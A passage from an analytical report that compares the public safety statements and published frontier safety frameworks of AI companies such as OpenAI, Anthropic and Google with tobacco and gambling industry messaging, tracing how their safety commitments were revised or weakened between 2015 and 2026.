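The industry usually defends itself by saying that most people bet without serious harm. Goss and Mangrum's estimates support this on debt. Even if betting put one in ten new bettors behind on a debt, the other nine avoided that harm. But this also weakens the case for general slogans, because a message addressed to everyone is a poor way to reach one person in ten.

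Companies also point to the reach of their messages. The Senet Group claimed that most players had heard of its campaign, which is plausible because about 40% of British gambling companies displayed the slogan in 2018. But *Emergent gambling advertising* (Torrance, John and colleagues, 2021) reports that the industry spent an estimated £1.5 billion on marketing that year and that gambling advertisements gave little space to reducing harm.

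The Senet Group's chair defended the campaign's cheerful tone by arguing that lecturing people can have the opposite effect. Newall and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that people may resist a message they see too often and that frightening messages may make ashamed gamblers look away. This is a good argument against scolding gamblers, but a message can state the odds without scolding them.

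Referring gamblers to help is easier to defend. Clark, writing for the University of California, quotes Taylor and colleagues as saying legalisation may "make it easier for individuals to seek help for gambling problems". A licensed app can show a helpline number, which an illegal bookmaker has little reason to do. But few people with gambling problems seek help, and some of those Marko and colleagues interviewed had found professional support hard to get.

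Deposit limits and self-exclusion, which lets customers bar themselves from betting, are the most promising part of the defence, because they can stop a bet that a slogan only discourages. Gamblers told Marko and colleagues that both were easy to get around, but the researchers had recruited people whose gambling had already caused housing problems, so they would have missed anyone whom a limit had protected. Newall and colleagues similarly say that budgets may only work if gamblers can't easily get at more money. A limit with one bookmaker won't stop a customer who can open an account with another. A binding limit across all bookmakers would, but the companies would lose some of the revenue they earn from their heaviest customers.

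## What AI companies said in public, 2015 to 2025

Several founders of AI companies warned about the technology before their companies had products to sell, whereas cigarette companies and bookmakers sold their products long before they warned anyone about them. Before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015, Elon Musk had called AI potentially the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015). Sam Altman, another co-founder who later became OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate it.

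### The comparison with tobacco

Critics tend to compare AI companies with cigarette makers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes this comparison for 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly recruited European scientists to argue against rules on second-hand smoke. The paper likens the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement" of 1954 to Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, in which he admitted that Facebook had not done enough to prevent abuse and promised to do better. It also cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

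Abdalla and Abdalla's main evidence is the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from one of the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla think such funding can influence research even if nobody intends it to.

The figure does not show that the companies singled out researchers who might criticise them, because by the same count 48 of 83 AI researchers of all kinds, also 58%, had received such money. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim to prove intent, since no lawsuit had opened the companies' files as lawsuits had opened the tobacco companies' files. They also admitted choosing the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes. That reaction may persuade readers to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it is not evidence that the two industries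 behave alike.

One objection to the comparison is that AI has large benefits. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people think the big technology companies have done more good than harm. AI companies are closer to distillers, who could run a profitable business without heavy drinkers, because a developer would lose little revenue if criminals stopped using its models to write malware. But some researchers fear that people will lose control of very capable systems. The comparison with distillers fails for that danger, because the companies are trying to build and sell more capable systems.

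Another objection is that the gravest risks are unproven. Cigarette companies had studies of smokers with cancer, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no victims to study. An executive who calls such a catastrophe unlikely is not denying evidence as cigarette companies did. The victims would also include people who had never used the product, so telling customers to be careful would not protect them. This objection is weaker for harms to users. For example, OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that its products contributed to suicides, and evidence about such cases can be gathered now.

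The founders' early warnings are the hardest fact to fit into the comparison, because no cigarette company warned about cancer before it sold cigarettes. They are also harder to interpret than a warning that cigarettes kill, which never helped to sell any, because telling investors that a technology could transform or endanger the world suggests that it is powerful. Some critics therefore dismiss the AI warnings as advertising. Advertising can't fully explain warnings that the founders gave before they had a company to advertise, though it may explain why they kept giving them.

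### OpenAI before it had customers

OpenAI's founders had much the same suspicion about revenue that this report examines. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit whose research was "free from financial obligations", which would let it "better focus on a positive human impact". It also warned that human-level AI could do great damage to society "if built or used incorrectly".

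In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the commitment would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

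OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The promise resembles one a Philip Morris executive made in 1954, that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful. OpenAI was more specific, since it gave an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." But it left itself to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and said it would settle the details case by case. By the end of 2025 it had not announced that any rival met the condition.

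OpenAI soon needed more money than donors would give. In March 2019, it created a company that could pay investors, capping the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). It told investors that its duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race. The warning made OpenAI's commitment more credible because it could have put off some investors.

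| Date | OpenAI's public position | Its finances |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A nonprofit can put a good outcome for all before its own interest | $1 billion pledged by donors |
| April 2018 | It would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI | Still a nonprofit, with no commercial product |
| March 2019 | Its mission comes before investors' returns | First investors' returns capped at 100 times their stake |
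| May 2023 | Government should license the most capable models | Under $30 million of revenue in 2022 |
| May 2025 | Prior government approval would be "disastrous" | About $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 |

The revenue figures come from press reports, because OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Altman first testified to the Senate in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. When a senator asked what rules he would make, he said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that Altman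 went further than the IBM witness, who did not think a new agency was necessary.

Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He was rejecting something close to his own earlier proposal, because a licence that a company needs before it can release a model is a form of prior approval.

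Altman's reversal was only partial. Cruz had asked him a leading question, and at the same hearing Altman agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. He also accepted a single federal framework if it was "light touch", according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. But he had changed his mind about who should set the rules. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could shut a developer down, but by 2025 he thought the industry should work out its own standards, which a government body might then adopt.

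Altman's written statements changed too. In 2023 he described OpenAI's testing in detail and discussed disinformation, children's safety and cyberattacks in separate sections (Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). In 2025 he gave the risks of AGI three sentences, the last about how thoroughly OpenAI tested its models. He had already said in 2023 that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he extended the claim to AGI, which nobody had built, and predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

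Part of this difference comes from the hearings themselves. The first was called "Oversight of AI" and the second "Winning the AI Race". A different party was also in power by the second hearing (Tech Brew, 2025). In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the prevailing mood, but these are two explanations that need to be considered separately.

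Comparing OpenAI with Microsoft helps separate the effect of revenue growth from that of politics. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both supported licences for the most capable models. In May 2025, Smith appeared alongside Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements". OpenAI's revenue had grown more than a hundredfold in between, while Microsoft's had grown by about a third. Both companies reversed their positions despite this difference, which suggests that politics mattered more than revenue. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had its own AI products to protect.

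The model of self-regulation also fits OpenAI's change of position on licensing. In 2023 senators from both parties wanted to regulate AI, so a company that expected a law had good reason to help design it. Critics suspected that OpenAI also supported licensing because it would burden smaller competitors. By 2025 a federal licensing law was very unlikely, and OpenAI no longer gained anything by supporting one.

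OpenAI had been less eager for specific laws than Altman's first testimony implied. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the year before not to treat its general-purpose models as "high-risk" by default. In August 2024, before the presidential election, it opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI said such rules should be federal. Both positions are compatible with wanting a national licence, but they show that Altman's support for licensing, which carried no risk for him while no bill was before Congress, was poor evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an actual bill.

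### Musk, Google and Anthropic

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nevada records show that he had incorporated a company called X.AI about two weeks earlier. He announced xAI in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Elon Musk sacrificed little by signing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, since a pause would have held back OpenAI while he caught up. xAI had no revenue then, but the revenue he hoped for might explain his conduct. At xAI's launch he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic. He dropped the restraint he had asked of others but continued to support regulation. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, even though it would have applied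 to xAI.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The principles appeared to cost Google money that October, when it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them.

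Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI development. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the list with promises of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. An outsider can check whether a company makes weapons much more easily than whether its oversight is appropriate.

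Revenue is a plausible motive, because Google's cloud business grew from about $6 billion in 2018 to $43 billion in 2024 and governments were important customers. But Google won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, while the pledge was still in force, so the pledge did not exclude it from all military work. Competitors had also relaxed their limits on military use. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google may have dropped its pledge because keeping it after competitors had relaxed their limits would no longer have prevented much military use of AI.

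Fast growth did not lead every company to soften its message. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tripled its annualised revenue to about $3 billion in the first five months of 2025. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In June he opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and in September Anthropic endorsed a California law requiring large developers to publish safety policies. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has built its reputation on caution, so it may lose fewer customers through frank warnings than a competitor would, and may even gain some.

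### How often OpenAI wrote "safe"

OpenAI wrote about safety far more often as its revenue grew. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted how often 75 groups of related words appeared in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The "safe" row combines "safe", "safety" and "safely". "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

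| Word | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| responsible | 8 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of "safe" rose almost 29-fold, from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim about revenue, that companies say less about a harm as they earn more from it. But the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year, and it is less than sixfold when measured from 2019.

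These are also raw counts, which rise when a company publishes more or longer articles. OpenAI had far more products to write about in 2024 than in 2021, which must explain some of the increase.

Word counts also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, but OpenAI mostly used it then as a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. Some of the mentions of "safe" in 2019 come from the name of a software tool, Safety Gym.

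Wilfley and colleagues therefore also looked at the phrases around the word. In the early years they found phrases such as "concrete safety problem". By 2023 and 2024 OpenAI was writing about a "safety security committee", and by mid-2025 about a "safety check" and "safety testing". This shift to more procedural language matters because a sentence about a procedure describes the company's work and may leave out the danger. "We do not know how to control a system smarter than we are" and "the model passed our safety checks" each add one to the count, but only the first gives readers reason to worry.

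This also has an innocent explanation. A laboratory with no products can only discuss safety as an unsolved problem, while a company with hundreds of millions of users has tests and incidents to report, and critics would rightly complain if it didn't. Procedural language is a loss only if it replaced discussion of unsolved problems, and the count can't establish whether it did.

Wilfley and colleagues attach more importance to how rarely the word "ethics" appears, which they interpret as a sign of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to improve a reputation. They found some form of the word in 3.8% of the web articles, compared with 17% of OpenAI's research publications. Like ExxonMobil, OpenAI used different language for scientists and for the public. But ExxonMobil's advertisements contradicted its research, whereas a company can discuss bias or harm to children without using the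 word "ethics". The finding is therefore much weaker evidence about OpenAI's sincerity than about its vocabulary.

### The missing "safely"

American charities have to describe their mission in an annual tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions that OpenAI's nonprofit gave for each year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What the description said about safety |
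|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Its goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same goal, and AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI replaced the whole description of its mission with one sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change and argued that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. The return became public in November 2025, a month after OpenAI finished converting into a more conventional for-profit company, in which the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares.

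The mission statement in OpenAI's new tax return no longer contained the word "safely", but OpenAI had used almost exactly the same sentence in public for seven years, since its 2018 Charter. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and it still had a similar sentence on its website in 2026. In his 2023 testimony, Altman described the mission once without mentioning safety and once as ensuring that people build and use AI "safely and beneficially".

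The word's history also fits poorly with the claim about revenue. OpenAI added "safely" to the description after Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and kept it for only two years. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, states that the word was in every earlier return, but the phrase used from the start was the weaker "safe AI technology". Gioino also quotes OpenAI's defence that its words had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity".

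The change still matters somewhat, because a tax return carries more legal weight than a web page. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. Ebrahim adds that directors will be harder to hold responsible for safety if the mission does not mention it. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general partly addresses this by giving a safety committee the power to halt releases. It also requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, which makes the mission's wording more important. When Ebrahim wrote, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

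OpenAI deleted another phrase from the 2024 return that bears more directly on revenue. Until then it had called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though it had been raising money from investors since 2019. The deletion came about five years after that fundraising began and made the description more accurate.

OpenAI drew less notice when it removed an earlier "safely" from its founding announcement. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) copied the original text the day it came out, including the statement that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". It is unclear when or why OpenAI made the edit. A commercial motive is not obvious, because the original word gave OpenAI a reason to keep its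 technology to itself, which it later did.

The edit affects the word count. Wilfley and colleagues' table shows no mentions of "safe" in 2015, but the original announcement contained one, so they probably counted the edited text. A study based on a company's current website can miss warnings the company has removed.

### Employees who left

Employees who worked on safety can say more once they have left, and some left for that reason. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly, but he still felt that working there limited what he could say.

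Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. Google was already using such models in its search engine, so the paper concerned a technology it earned money from.

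The best-known departures came from OpenAI in 2024:

| Person | Role | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Jan Leike | Joint head of the team on controlling future AI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and joint head of the same team | Wanted to pursue another project; expected OpenAI to build safe AGI |
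| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for AGI | Wanted more freedom to publish; thought no laboratory was ready |

Leike's complaint comes closest to the claim about revenue, because he blamed OpenAI's focus on products. He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him an interest in the comparison but doesn't make his account false. Sutskever, who led the same team and left the same week, publicly said he was confident in OpenAI, although he soon founded his own company devoted to safe AI.

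Kokotajlo's criticism is more credible because he was willing to lose money to make it. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. He refused, with about $1.7 million at stake. After journalists reported the arrangement in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take anyone's shares. Because of the arrangement, other former employees' silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

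Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. This is one critic's estimate, and some of those who left may have done so for better offers. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these specialists in or before the year its website used the word "safe" most often.

Their departure may have left fewer people inside OpenAI to object to milder messages, but it can't explain Altman's change of position on licensing, because he was chief executive at both hearings.

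## What AI companies promised in their safety policies, 2023 to 2026

AI developers made their most specific safety promises in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that explain how they test their most capable models for severe dangers and how they will respond to the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and by 2025 twelve companies had one. Because a framework sets out conditions in writing, anyone can compare two versions to see which promises a company kept, changed or dropped as its revenue grew.

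### One rule from trigger to consequence

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say a safety framework should cover how a company looks for dangers, how much risk it accepts, which safeguards it uses and who makes the decisions. The central promises are if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must have a certain level of protection in place, or stop developing or releasing the model until it does.

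Anthropic's 2025 rule on chemical and biological weapons, for example, applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. The model needed safeguards that Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, but it had to pause training any equally capable model until the security was in place. It promised to delete the weights as a last resort.

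In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Its models had approached the threshold, but the company could not be sure they had crossed it. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs" and so did not need to pause.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, and its stated reason was that misuse was more likely to come from tricking the model than from an employee stealing it. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company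 had learned something or found the standard inconvenient.

### How much the frameworks committed companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken its promise.

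AI companies have had far less time to develop their methods than airlines or nuclear operators, so low scores are partly to be expected. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written down, so the scores do not show what they do in practice.

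Each score also applies to only one version of a framework. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced less than three months after the study appeared. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, but they did not track revisions systematically.

### Changes that companies did not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected all 43 public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks that were still available, and each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and looked for material changes, meaning changes to a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu counted edits such as replacing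 "will" with "may" and excluded spelling corrections.

Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's account of the revision would know about each change. A change is announced (A) if the account identifies it and its direction. It is partially announced (P) if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. If the account doesn't mention it even that vaguely, it is silent (S). The silent revision rate comes in two versions:

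- strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)
- lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Microsoft made 21 material changes in its 2026 revision. In its account of the revision, it announced 3 of them, partially announced 5 and left out 13. Its rate of unannounced changes is therefore 86% (18/21) on the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 62% (13/21) on the lenient measure, which does not.

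| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakenings, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
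| Microsoft, 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 64% of material changes were silent under the strict standard, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and 30% under the lenient one, which does not. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its danger thresholds. One of them had described AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", which made the threshold harder to test.

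Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If we include them, the share falls to about 48% of the roughly 480 material changes. Each change counts equally in these percentages, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

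Companies were less open about weakening their policies than about strengthening them. They did not make the direction of the change clear for 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They gave no hint of 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies were less open about weakenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, but four of the eight contained no more than four strengthenings each.

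Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about its 2026 rewrite, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard. The company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for one earlier revision and for the next four, but not for this one, its largest. In one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two unclear. California's law requires companies to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, but not to list each change. Zhu proposes requiring such a list.

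### How far to trust the count

Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the documents independently. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first coding, and Claude models did the checks. A coder from outside Anthropic would have been better, because the company's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used for the silence figures, although the results do not make Anthropic look good.

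The models' ratings matched Zhu's well on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They matched much less well on what a company had announced, with scores of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for a tentative conclusion. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on where we draw the line between a vague mention and none. The strict rate is 49% if we count sections of a framework rather than single commitments.

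Zhu did not compare AI companies with other industries, so we do not know whether banks or airlines describe revisions to their voluntary policies any better. The finding that most changes to existing promises weakened them held up in every check, so it is more secure than the estimate of how many changes the companies did not mention. Neither finding shows that anyone meant to hide a change.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

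In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Zhu counts this as an announced weakening because OpenAI included it in a list of twelve changes.

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause that lets it lower its safety standard when a rival is careless. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI can now lower its standard because of a rival's conduct, even though the danger from its own model stays the same.

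Critics disagreed about the motive. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed its decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and monitor for violations, which moved some of the responsibility from the developer to the user. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues" when he commented on this change. A researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was reasonable because such risks are hard to test for before release.

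OpenAI did not announce every change to its safety policy. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety there, complained that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Zhu's comparison supports his description of the change as quiet. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that versions derived from a model below the "high" threshold would not ordinarily need additional safety measures, but did not include this in its list of changes. The list also omitted that OpenAI, which had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, would now do so at its own discretion.

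By September 2026 OpenAI had not published another full version. In May 2026 it added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in stages:

| Version | When Anthropic said it would stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures |
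| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training was as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it had a clear lead with a "highly capable" model but no strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or when all competitors with such models had strong safeguards that it did not yet match |
| 3.4, July 2026 | In the same two cases, and it would "strongly consider pausing" in others |

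"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Zhu cites Anthropic's policy change between 2023 and 2024 as a prominent example of a silent weakening, because it replaced a general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly" and use temporary measures. That reading is debatable, since Anthropic said in its account of the revision that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it still had a rule for pausing training in 2025.

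The promise had always been conditional. A footnote to the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic benefited from that impression for over two years and did little to correct it.

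When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026, it publicly gave three reasons. It had found its thresholds ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but longer studies remained inconclusive. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve the most demanding safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

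Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put it at a disadvantage, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

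Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises for more capable models. But they feared that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic did.

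In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. It has met some of the goals. In October 2026, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it found weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its target date for doing so was January 2027.

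Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. By version 3.4, it promised this for at least 200 employees and offered the others a copy with minimal redactions.

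After dropping the commitment, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Without the commitment, though, customers and regulators could not have counted on the pause in advance.

### Revenue, competition, learning and law

If revenue caused the weakening, companies that depend mainly on AI for income should have weakened their promises more than companies with other income. Zhu's figures somewhat support this. Weakenings made up 88% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments over its two traced revisions and 94% of OpenAI's, compared with 62% at the other five companies together. However, xAI was also founded to build AI, and its share was 65%. Anthropic may also have had more to weaken, since its first policy contained 73 commitments and Stelling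 and colleagues scored its framework highest. That does not explain OpenAI's share, because OpenAI started with 41 commitments, fewer than Meta's 49.

A promise to pause also became far more expensive for Anthropic to keep as its revenue grew. In 2023, when it had few customers, a pause would have cost it little.

The companies themselves cite competition to explain the changes, and the wording of their policies fits that explanation. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 and Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 both refer to what rivals do. Between those dates, Google DeepMind began to let comparisons with competitors' models influence its release decisions. But a company that falls behind its rivals usually loses customers, so revenue may influence the policies through competition. A company also has good reason to mention competition rather than revenue, because competition sounds like a pressure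 from outside.

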